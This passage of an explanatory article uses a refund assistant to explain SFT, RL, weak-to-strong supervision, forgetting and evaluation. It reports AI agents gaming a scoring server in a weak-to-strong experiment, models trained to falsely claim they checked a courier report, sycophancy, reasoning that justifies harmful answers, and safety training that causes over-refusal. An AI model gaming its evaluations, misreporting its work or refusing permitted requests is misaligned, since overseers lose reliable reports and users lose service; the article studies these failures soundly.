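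In each of those successes, though, researchers already knew which fault they wanted to fix and could measure it. Chen and colleagues restrict their claim to "well-characterized" failures for this reason. Better data can probably close most gaps that somebody has found, but it offers much weaker assurance about undiscovered gaps, and a model with broader work will have more of them. An assistant with three possible decisions and a written policy is therefore in a far better position than a general agent with access to a company's email.

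The retailer can narrow its own gap further by deciding what the model should do when the policy doesn't cover a case. It could write 30 examples about unusual situations, as different from one another as possible, each with a reply explaining that the policy doesn't apply and that a member of staff will decide. These would take 6 hours to write and would teach the model a general rule for unfamiliar cases. The model would still have to recognise a case as unfamiliar, which is hard when, for example, a recalled toaster looks very much like a faulty one.

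## Long tasks and tasks that labellers cannot judge

So far the refund assistant has read one message and made one decision. Suppose the retailer wants it to handle a return from start to finish: find the order, ask for a photograph, book the courier, check the parcel in, pay the refund and close the ticket. This might take 50 steps, and the retailer could train the assistant on records of clerks doing it. But the records cover only the situations that competent clerks got into, and on some steps the clerks can't tell whether they were right. Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, helps much more with unfamiliar situations than with steps the clerks can't judge.

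### How one mistake leads to others

If the assistant gets each step wrong 1% of the time, independently, its chance of completing all 50 steps correctly is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5%, and its chance of making at least one error is 39.5%.

The damage from an error depends on whether the assistant recovers. Suppose it attaches the wrong order to the ticket at step 6. No clerk in the records did that, so no example shows what to do when the photograph and the order don't match. The 1% error rate came from situations that clerks reached, and in this one the rate may be far higher. An assistant that always recovers at the next step gets an average of 0.5 steps wrong per return. One that never recovers gets every step after its first error wrong, and averages 10.9. If the job grows to 100 steps, the average doubles to 1 for the assistant that recovers, but more than triples to 37 for the one that doesn't.

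Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on this loss. Let H be the number of steps, J the expected number of correct steps, and ε the rate at which the model departs from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator reaches. Then

J(demonstrator) − J(model) ≤ εH²

The model makes a mistake in at most a share εH of jobs, and the first mistake in a job can spoil up to H steps. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, the worst-case bound is therefore 25 lost steps. It exceeds 10.9 mainly because it counts all 50 steps as lost, including those before the mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also caps the loss at H steps, so at a 1% error rate the bound allows every step to be lost in jobs of 100 steps or more.

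One remedy is to collect labels in the situations that the model itself reaches. In DAgger, the model acts, and the demonstrator then marks the right action at each point, including after the model's mistakes. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) restates DAgger's guarantee, which replaces H² with μH, where μ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If staff can correct any mistake with a loss of two steps, the bound falls from 25 lost steps to 1. If a single mistake can ruin the whole job, μ is as large as H and the guarantee is no better than before.

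*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that quadratic growth can be avoided even without these extra labels. The result concerns models trained with log loss (cross-entropy). Lowering this loss raises the probability the model gives to the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions. If a clerk always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model gives the clerk's full sequence a probability of 0.95, the model does the job exactly as the clerk would 95% of the time, whether the job has 50 steps or 500. The number of demonstrations needed to reach that probability depends on how many different policies the model could represent, not directly on the number of steps.

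The table gives the growth in the model's shortfall for a fixed number of demonstrations by a consistent demonstrator.

| | Same weights at every step | Separate weights for each step |
|---|---|---|
| The whole job earns one score | No growth with H | Grows with H |
| Every step earns a score | Grows with H | Grows with H² |

A language model uses the same weights throughout, so the better column applies. The other conditions are harder to meet. The model must be able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour, which is impossible if a clerk acted on a phone call that the record omits. The demonstrator must also be consistent, but the retailer's records come from many clerks with different habits. When demonstrators vary their choices and every step earns a score, growth can become quadratic again, although Foster and colleagues show that it stays linear under a condition similar to being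 able to recover from mistakes.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall stayed level or fell slightly as the task got longer. Results for text generation were broadly similar but less clear. Foster and colleagues still expect imitation to be unstable in some practical settings, for reasons the theory doesn't yet capture.

The retailer can test its own assistant by running 40 returns in a test copy of its systems. At a 1% error rate per step, about 16 of the returns would contain a mistake. Staff could find the first wrong step in each of these, write the correct actions from that point on, and add these recoveries to the training set.

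### The labeller's ceiling

A customer wants £900 back for a television with a cracked screen and attaches a courier's damage report. The retailer's guide treats a courier report as proof of when the damage happened, so the clerk approves the refund. But the report is a forgery, with the right logo and a plausible parcel number. A second clerk and senior staff read the ticket and agree with the first clerk.

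Suppose 100 tickets each include a courier report, and 20 of the reports are forged. Staff spot five crude forgeries and approve the other 95 claims. The rule "approve unless the report looks fake" fits every label. A model that detected all 20 forgeries would disagree with 15 labels and score 85, while a model that approved the same 95 claims as the staff would score 100. Training and testing on these labels therefore both favour a model that judges by appearance over one that makes distinctions the staff can't. More labels can reduce the effect of random errors, but they can't remove these 15, because everyone who reads the ticket sees the same convincing document.

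A model can learn to make false claims that labellers cannot check. Suppose staff compare two notes that the assistant might leave on the ticket, "I confirmed this report with the courier" and "I could not confirm this report". If they can't see whether the assistant contacted the courier, they will probably prefer the first note because it sounds more helpful, whether or not it is true. Training on their choice teaches the assistant to claim that it has checked. Training on users' ratings made GPT-4o more flattering in a similar way.

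*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, was motivated by a larger version of the problem. It gives the example of a model more capable than any person that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run, so their labels would be poor.

Another source of evidence would help more with forged reports than a more experienced labeller would. Looking up the parcel number in the courier's system takes a minute and would expose most forgeries. Where no such source exists, the retailer has to hope that the model becomes more accurate than the labels it learns from.

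### Strong models with weak teachers

That hope isn't absurd. A capable model may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task is meant. Burns and colleagues tested this by substituting a small model for the fallible human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to find its best performance. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

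PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

For example, if the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student trained on its labels is right 80% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of ten million. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained by a teacher at about the level of GPT-2. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where the teacher disagreed, raised this to nearly 80%. But no method worked in every setting. Results were particularly poor for reward modelling, the task closest to judging an assistant's work, in which the student learns to predict which chatbot responses people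 prefer.

Later research found limits to this effect. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the PGR on an image task fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the teacher must generalise well and have accurate confidence. It also concludes that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes.

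Burns and colleagues also point out that a small model's mistakes may be harder to imitate than a person's. Large models are trained on a great deal of text about what people believe and find persuasive, so "what a clerk would accept" may be as easy for them to learn as "what is genuine". The 15 good forgeries follow this pattern. The pretraining data also contained good human work on tasks like the ones tested, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out.

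In April 2026, Anthropic reported an attempt to automate the search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run experiments, a forum for sharing findings and a server that returned the PGR of any solution they submitted. A teacher with half a billion parameters trained a student with 4 billion to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

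Several of their methods chose which of the teacher's labels to trust. One kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted patterns in the student's internal representations, and scored 0.75. A simpler one trained the student first on the teacher's most confident labels, then on all of them, and scored 0.68.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the agents' methods performed on tasks the agents had not worked on. Their best method scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code, and the code score was still double the best from the methods the researchers had tuned. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made code results worse. The researchers also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It improved results by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

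The agents also found ways to cheat. Some changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed the right label. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries but had not predicted any of them.

The experiment shows that AI agents can make fast progress on weak supervision when someone can score the results. However, the score came from correct labels, which nobody has for a task that people can't judge. Wen and colleagues chose the problem because it had a clear score, and suggest that good methods might later transfer to work without one. The retailer would likewise need a small set of reports that the courier has confirmed as real or forged, to test whether the assistant has become more accurate than the labels it learned from.

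### Does RL generalise better than SFT?

In RL, the model trains on its own attempts, so it practises in the situations that its mistakes lead to. This directly addresses compounding error, and many researchers have also credited RL with teaching rules that carry over to new cases. The best-known evidence is from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used a card game where the model must combine four cards to make 24, and a navigation task based on real streets. In training, the jack, queen and king counted as 10, and directions used compass points. In the test, the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the directions were "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule each time.

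All the models started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, and were then trained with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of compute. The navigation figures measure correct steps, and the card figures measure solved games.

| Task with the changed rule | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
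| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The collapse after SFT is more striking than the gains from RL, which are small in the card game. RL also used a verifier, a program that checked each answer and returned feedback on what was wrong so that the model could try again. RL improved the result on the changed card rule by 6 points with ten checks per problem, but by only 0.5 points with one.

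*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* traced much of the SFT failure to prompts that never varied. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model can ignore that sentence and still fit every example. The researchers tested this on the card game and a box-pushing puzzle by stating a new rule in the prompt but scoring the answers by the old one. In most cases, the fine-tuned models scored about as well as on their training task, so they were still following the old rule. Varying the stated rule during training largely fixed this, which makes the failure a case of underspecification that better examples can prevent.

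Hou, Zhang and colleagues object in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) that earlier comparisons gave SFT less data than RL. In their RL training, the model wrote eight solutions per maths problem, while a typical SFT set has one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse than RL. With about 39,000 correct solutions, matching the number RL had produced, SFT came close to RL's score. With all 138,000 solutions, including 98,000 with wrong final answers, it did about as well as RL, possibly because many of the wrong solutions contained useful steps.

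The best SFT result beat RL, but 90% of its training data came from the RL-trained model, so somebody had to run RL first. The result is good evidence that the cross-entropy loss doesn't prevent generalisation, but much weaker evidence that a company can skip RL and get the same examples elsewhere.

The length of training matters too. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass, the model was better at maths, little better elsewhere, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on hard science questions had risen from 44% before training to 63%, and its coding score from 38% to 55%. Training on poor solutions instead lowered the scores from those same starting points to 38% and 20%. Weaker models gained little even from good solutions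 and mostly learned to write at length.

The trained models became less safe as their reasoning improved. Ren and colleagues found that the models sometimes reasoned their way to answering harmful requests, for instance by concluding that the answer was for educational purposes. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning reduced safety much less. The earlier advice to include reasons in the retailer's demonstrations still holds, but a model that learns to reason can also use reasoning to justify a bad decision.

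On this evidence, SFT generalises well when the examples are varied, plentiful, correct and explained, and the model is strong enough to learn from them. RL produces much of that variety during training, but for SFT somebody has to collect it.

### Which method forgets more?

A model that learns to handle refunds can lose other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much RL and SFT cause this forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, and in a robot model trained to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills that each method could reach. RL improved the new skill while scores on older ones hardly changed. SFT reached similar levels on the new skill only by losing much more of the old ones.

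They attribute the difference to how far the model's answers on the new task move from its original answers. The measure is the KL divergence, which for a single input is

KL = Σ p(old) · log(p(old) / p(new))

summed over the possible outputs. In the worked training step on the cracked screen, for example, the probabilities of approve, decline and escalate went from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32, a KL divergence of about 0.16.

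To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task in which a network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so "8" was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. Many different sets of labels are perfect for this task. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on this task, and 71% in the language models. They then worked out which perfect labels were closest to the network's existing answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. So the labels caused the forgetting, and RL does well because it reinforces answers the model already tends to give.

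*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also reports less forgetting with RL, in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and gives the same explanation, that the model trains on its own output. Correct answers that the model wrote before training did not prevent forgetting, but fresh ones written at the start of each pass reduced it substantially. The retailer could therefore have the assistant write new drafts of its replies after the first pass, although staff would have to check them again.

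The KL divergence explanation has at least one exception. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model kept more of its old ability than the SFT model did, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's. The researchers suggest that SFT overwrote more of the internal circuits behind the old ability. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows mathematically, in a very simple model, that SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour entirely, and that mixing in old examples prevents this. This supports the retailer's decision to include 180 general examples.

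*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) raises a more practical challenge, arguing that much of the reported forgetting came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In one of the earlier tool-use experiments, a lower rate and smaller batches of examples reduced SFT's score on the new task by about 1 point but left its score on the old tasks 9 points higher. In another, SFT with different settings matched RL on the new task and lost almost nothing on the old ones. Chen, Razin and colleagues had tried a lower rate and found that the model failed to learn the task fully, so the newer result depends on searching the settings carefully.

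The result also depends on the task. On questions from the American bar exam, the best SFT settings gained 23 points and lost 10 on older abilities. A method that trains on the model's own output, with the demonstrations as a guide, gained 27 and lost 5. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of no more than 3 points, SFT gained only 7 and the other method gained 19. The advantage of on-model training therefore survives careful tuning in at least some cases, but lowering the learning rate is much cheaper, so the retailer should try that first. The training loss did not reveal forgetting, so the retailer has to test old abilities directly. In these experiments, three tests (general knowledge, maths and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine.

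### What RL needs and what it inherits

RL needs a way to score any output the model might write, including ones that nobody foresaw. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) list the other drawbacks as complicated reward design, unstable training and the expense of generating many attempts.

RL also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If the assistant completes a return correctly once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time, so training rarely has a success to reinforce. Chu and colleagues found that every RL run on the card game failed when they skipped the initial SFT, because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the verifier could not score. RL also failed when the starting model had been through too much SFT, because the model kept following the old rule. RL training therefore often begins with demonstrations.

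The score has the same weaknesses as a label. It can measure a proxy, fail to cover some cases, or come from people who can't tell a real report from a forged one. A reward model trained on their comparisons learns the limits of their judgement along with their preferences. RL can make the result worse, because it optimises for whatever scores highest. With SFT, the assistant would write "I confirmed this with the courier" about as often as the clerks did in their notes. If reviewers score such notes higher, RL pushes that share towards 100%, whether or not the assistant has contacted anyone.

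For the 50-step return, the retailer could reasonably start with SFT on clerks' records and then use RL for steps that software can check, such as refunding the price paid to the original card. It should not use RL on staff ratings of damage reports. For those reports, the assistant should look up the parcel number with the courier, and the score should depend on the system's log of that lookup rather than on the assistant's account of it.

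## Testing what the model learned and deciding what to add

The retailer has trained a refund assistant and must decide which refunds the assistant may settle without a clerk. The best evidence so far is that the copy saved after the third pass scored 91 out of 100 on the comparison tickets. The retailer can't tell from that score how the assistant will handle a refund for a recalled toaster or a customer who argues for five messages, or how it will behave after next spring's retraining.

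### Six tests, from the training set outwards

It makes sense to begin with the tests closest to the training examples, because they take the least work and a bad result there makes the later tests pointless.

| Test | Failures it can reveal | Failures it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training tickets again | Examples the model never learned, labels that contradict each other | Everything about new messages |
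| Held-out tickets of the same kinds | Memorising, a bad mix of examples | Cases that the records don't contain |
| Altered tickets | Reliance on a misleading clue, a rule learned too broadly or too narrowly | Weaknesses nobody thought to probe |
| Different kinds of task | Lost abilities, lessons that spread too far or not far enough | Bad behaviour that needs a particular cue |
| Multi-turn audits | Giving way under pressure, false claims to have checked something | Rare failures, and anything the auditor doesn't provoke |
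| Live samples | Changes in customers, products and policy | Failures too rare for the sample, mistakes the reviewers can't see |

The third copy gets 582 of its 600 training tickets right. The 18 misses are worth reading, but even a perfect score would only show that the model can reproduce the labels it was trained on.

OpenAI recommends that held-out data have roughly the same variety of inputs and responses as the training set. That makes the comparison fair, but any kind of ticket missing from training will be missing from the test too. The 91 is also slightly inflated, because the retailer used those tickets to choose among four saved copies, and a copy could be chosen partly by luck. The 100 tickets that senior staff answered don't have this problem, as long as the retailer uses them only once.

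Staff make altered tickets by taking one that the assistant handles correctly and changing a single detail. Some changes should reverse the decision, such as moving a fault from day 80 to day 100 or adding "I dropped it on Sunday". Others, such as a different name, worse spelling or a ruder tone, should not affect it. Fifty tickets with four changes each give 200 tests, and staff can take the right answers from the policy.

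Tests on different tasks should include requests that the policy doesn't cover and jobs the assistant could do before training, such as adding up two partial refunds, because good results on refunds are no evidence about either.

In a multi-turn audit, a second model plays the customer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used an open-source tool called Petri for this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. An auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for up to five turns, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The retailer's auditor could play a customer who claims that a manager promised a refund, or one who threatens a bad review after a correct refusal. The refund examples are mostly single messages, so they barely cover this kind of conversation.

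Audits can miss serious problems. In a 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. Tests for a behaviour are easy to design once somebody has seen it, and Anthropic has since added some, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits.

### What a clean result proves

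Suppose the assistant makes no wrong refusals in 300 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Since this is below 5%, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests without a failure gives nearly the same upper limit.

A rate of 1% would mean 1,000 wrong refusals in 100,000 tickets. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 tests with no failures, or about 150 hours of senior staff time at 3 minutes each. One failure in the 300 tests raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

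*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) names two conditions besides sample size. The tests must resemble what the model will meet in use, and the model must pass them because it has learned something more general than those particular items. Ordinary refund tickets resemble only what ordinary customers send. About three in 300 would report a fire, shock or injury, and passing all three is compatible with a failure rate of 63% on such tickets. The tests must also be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 tickets don't amount to 300 tests, because the model will tend to get all ten versions of a ticket right or all ten wrong.

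A clean result is even weaker evidence of an improvement. Suppose the retailer thinks retraining is equally likely to have halved the rate of wrong refusals or left it unchanged. If the old rate was 1%, then by Kaur's formula 520 clean tests reduce the probability that it is unchanged from 50% to about 7%. If the old rate was 0.1%, the same 520 tests reduce that probability only to 44%, because a model with a rate of either 0.1% or 0.05% would probably have passed them all.

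Harder tests help more than extra ones. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that makes a faulty model fail 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. If a model passes once, the odds that it is faulty are divided by nine. Getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the procedure also makes sound models fail 85% of the time, even five passes provide slightly less evidence than one pass did before. These rates are illustrative, but the same reasoning explains why altered tickets are so useful. A model that learned the 90-day rule can easily handle a fault reported on day 92, while one that learned to approve anything described as faulty is likely to get it wrong.

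The retailer must also decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran 90 prompts repeatedly, for 9,000 outputs per model. GPT-OSS wrote gibberish in 6.1% of its outputs, while Gemma wrote almost none but failed to refuse more often, so which model does worse depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

### Estimating failures that the tests did not produce

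A model can pass a test whether it gave the wrong answer a probability of 20% or one in a million, so measuring that probability gives more information about risk than the pass alone. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures over more queries than they tested. They measure the probability of the bad output for every test query and extrapolate from the ten highest. Their method assumes that the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

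For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing the bad output, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many queries shrank the exponent from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size. If that pattern holds, the exponent should shrink to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, where the worst query would have a chance of about 1.7%. Even though the test produced no bad outputs, the forecast is that some customer will probably send a message with a real chance of getting a bad reply.

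Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of dangerous chemical and biological instructions at 90,000 queries. 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, which is accurate enough to tell a minor problem from a serious one. But the method depends heavily on the ten worst queries and assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones.

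This is easy with the refund assistant because its decision is a single word, and the software can read that word's probability directly. Staff should look at the correct decisions where a wrong one was nearly as probable. If most of them involve replacement items, the retailer has found a weakness before it harms any customer.

### Better on one version of a question, useless on the other

A model can improve on its training task and still fail completely on a nearly identical one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They paired each of 375 multiple-choice science questions with two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B", and wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. After SFT on all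 1,500 combinations of question, label and character, the model answered as each character about half the time.

Next, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions with label A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, about what the original model had scored. On the same questions with label B, it fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on label B instead had the reverse effect.

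Let w be the share of responses in which the model answers as Alice. If each character is right about 60% of the time when it answers, accuracy is 0.6w under label A and 0.6(1 − w) under label B. Rewarding success under label A pushes w from 0.5 to 1, so accuracy doubles under label A and drops to zero under label B. Preliminary runs in which the model sampled its answers matched this, with accuracy under label A rising from 0.30 to 0.60. (The 0.40 comes from always taking the most likely token, which magnifies small imbalances between the characters.) The model kept the knowledge it needed for label B, but training had selected the character who refuses to use it, and testing only on held-out questions with label A would have shown only the improvement.

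The set-up is artificial because the researchers planted both characters, and real tasks don't come with a label that decides which character answers. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the failure occurs when nobody builds it in.

A second version used years as labels, with characters who stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 questions fixed the answers for 2025, and further training on 2026 questions fixed those for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing signs of the date from prompts where possible. The retailer can do this easily, because its software already calculates the days since delivery and can give the assistant that number instead of two calendar dates. It should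 also test on tickets from the latest month and from any channel missing from the training set, such as live chat.

### Retesting after every update

The next round of training may undo a behaviour that passes every test. In a single run by de la Fuente and Conmy, training on harmless general examples undid up to 88% of an earlier improvement. If training had cut harmful choices from 45% to 10%, for example, losing 88% of that improvement would bring them back to about 41%.

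The model's score on hard science questions recovered during the same training, so anyone who checked only that score would have concluded that the update improved the model. Reading the extra examples would not have revealed the problem either, because they contained nothing objectionable. A retailer that adds a batch of delivery questions to its assistant would be doing much the same thing.

Developers should therefore repeat all the stored tests after every update, including tests of behaviour that the update wasn't meant to affect. An update here means new training, a new underlying model, an edited prompt or a revised policy.

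The retailer should run the old and new versions side by side with the same judge. De la Fuente and Conmy found that one judge model flagged about twice as many murders as the one they finally used. In another comparison, a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when they measured both in the same session. Running both versions also saves time, because staff need to read only the tickets on which the decision changed. If 12 of 300 decisions change and ten of the changes are for the worse, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

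### Evidence that targeted training works

A developer can still repair a fault once a test has found it. Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study looked at AI agents that fixed ten faults in small open models. It measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, so moving from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap. In Anthropic's summary of the work, the share ranges from 26% to 96% across the ten faults.

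The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each fault, and this variety was essential. When a team working on the fault of obeying instructions hidden in a document optimised only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks the team had not used, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it made the model worse on the second. Anthropic had a similar experience when it trained a Claude model on cases like its own blackmail tests. If the retailer adds failed test tickets to its training set, it therefore needs new tickets for the next test.

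Chen and colleagues also compared training methods for sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter model. SFT alone closed at most 6.0% of the gap, however freely the agents could choose the data. Adding an objective that trained the model to match the token probabilities of a reference version of itself raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions on method raised it to 26.4%. The comparison covered one fault in one small model, with a single run for each condition, but it suggests that a company should stop adding demonstrations once they no longer help.

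In a trial closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some supervised alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced the score.

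Nobody can optimise against a fault so rare or new that it has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and their check for lost abilities could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten main runs passed this check, even though scores for following instructions fell in every run, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

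Some methods looked safe because they made the model refuse too much. In an experiment on harmful requests, the methods that closed the largest share of the gap on two benchmarks often failed a separate check because they made the model refuse harmless requests too. Similarly, a refund assistant that approves nothing can reach zero wrong approvals.

Paired tests check whether a model refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (1 December 2026) describes safety training for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models. Scale AI's benchmark pairs 500 dangerous requests with 500 harmless ones that look similar. Supervised fine-tuning cut one model's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without increasing refusals. Later stages, including training on pairs of better and worse responses, cut the score to 15.3, but the rate of refusing harmless requests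 rose from 8.0% to 12.5%.

In a second test, Scale asked another Nemotron model to sort people by traits such as guessed religion or national origin. After reinforcement learning, the model declined 59% of these requests, up from 8%, and still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the same tasks. It declined 54% of requests on two subjects absent from the training data.

This account comes from the vendor, Scale, which built the tests, carried out the training and sells the service. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) promotes the service with the same results. The training improved the model, but it still complied with 41% of the profiling requests on the first try. The paired design is worth copying whatever one makes of the scores. The retailer can pair every ticket the assistant should refuse with a near-identical one it should approve.

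### Matching the remedy to the weakness

More labels are the right answer to only some of the failures these tests uncover.

| Weakness | Typical sign | Remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is unclear | Careful staff disagree on the same ticket | Clearer labelling guide | Cases nobody has thought of |
| The labels are wrong | The model repeats the clerks' mistake on one ticket type | Better labels for that type | Mistakes that senior staff share |
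| The lesson is too narrow or too broad | Altered tickets fail where ordinary ones pass | Stated reasons and more varied examples | Reasons that the model writes but doesn't follow |
| The examples fit several sets of values | Odd choices in unfamiliar situations | Specification documents in training, or the guide in the prompt | Situations that the documents don't address |
| Errors build up over a long task | Good single steps but failed returns | RL on steps that software can score, plus examples of recovery | Steps with no reliable score |
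| A mistake is intolerable and a program can prevent it | Any failure at all | Hard-coded rule | Cases the program doesn't recognise |
| The ticket doesn't contain the deciding fact | Staff can't tell which answer is right | Human review with another source of evidence | Forgeries that fool the source too |

Hard-coded rules are worth considering first wherever they fit, because training only makes a mistake less likely. If the payment software blocks refunds larger than the original payment, a customer can't get double by persuading the assistant.

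The remedies can also interfere with one another. Stated reasons help little if the guide behind them is unclear, and RL on a bad score will spread the mistake faster than SFT would. So the retailer should fix the guide first, then the labels, and finally the training method.

### The launch decision

Suppose the retailer handles 100,000 refund tickets a year. Before the final trial, it writes down two conditions. Wrong approvals must cost less than the clerks' time would, and more than 99% of the refusals that reach customers must be correct.

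It then draws 1,000 tickets at random from four weeks of incoming messages. The assistant decides each one without sending anything, and clerks decide the same tickets without seeing its answers. Senior staff settle every disagreement and check a sample of the agreements, because the assistant and a clerk can make the same mistake.

| Assistant's decision | Tickets | Wrong | Wrong per 100,000 tickets | Who acts at launch |
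|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, under £50 | 460 | 9 | 900 | The assistant |
| Approve, £50 or more | 100 | 5 | 500 | A clerk checks first |
| Decline | 240 | 18 | 1,800 | A clerk checks first |
| Escalate | 170 | 42 | 4,200 | Staff, as now |
| Separate decisions for two items | 30 | 6 | 600 | A clerk checks first |

The assistant is right on 920 of the 1,000 tickets, but the types of error matter more than this total. More than half of the 80 mistakes are needless escalations, which waste a few minutes each.

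Small approvals meet the first condition. If the average refund in this group is £20, then 900 wrong approvals cost £18,000 a year. Checking all 46,000 by hand would take 2,300 hours, or £41,400 at £18 an hour. The trial results are consistent with an error rate of up to about 3.3%, which would raise the loss to £31,000, still less than the clerks would cost. However, the customers in the trial didn't know that a machine was approving small claims. Some may take advantage once they find out, so the payment software limits each customer to three automatic refunds a year.

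Refusals fail the second condition, because 18 of 240 (7.5%) were wrong. A clerk will check each one before it goes out, which takes 2 minutes a ticket, or 800 hours a year. Clerks may approve a wrong refusal because it is well written, so every month the retailer slips 20 refusals it knows are wrong into their queue and counts how many they stop. To let the assistant refuse customers on its own, the retailer would need a version that makes about 300 refusals in a new trial without a mistake.

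A hard-coded rule covers reports of fires, shocks and injuries. Any message containing a listed word, such as "smoke", "burnt" or "sparks", goes to staff whatever the assistant decides. The assistant can also escalate messages that the list misses. Staff write 300 varied reports to test the combination, and it catches all of them. That puts the miss rate below about 1% for reports like these. Such reports make up about 1% of tickets, or 1,000 a year, so up to ten a year could still get through.

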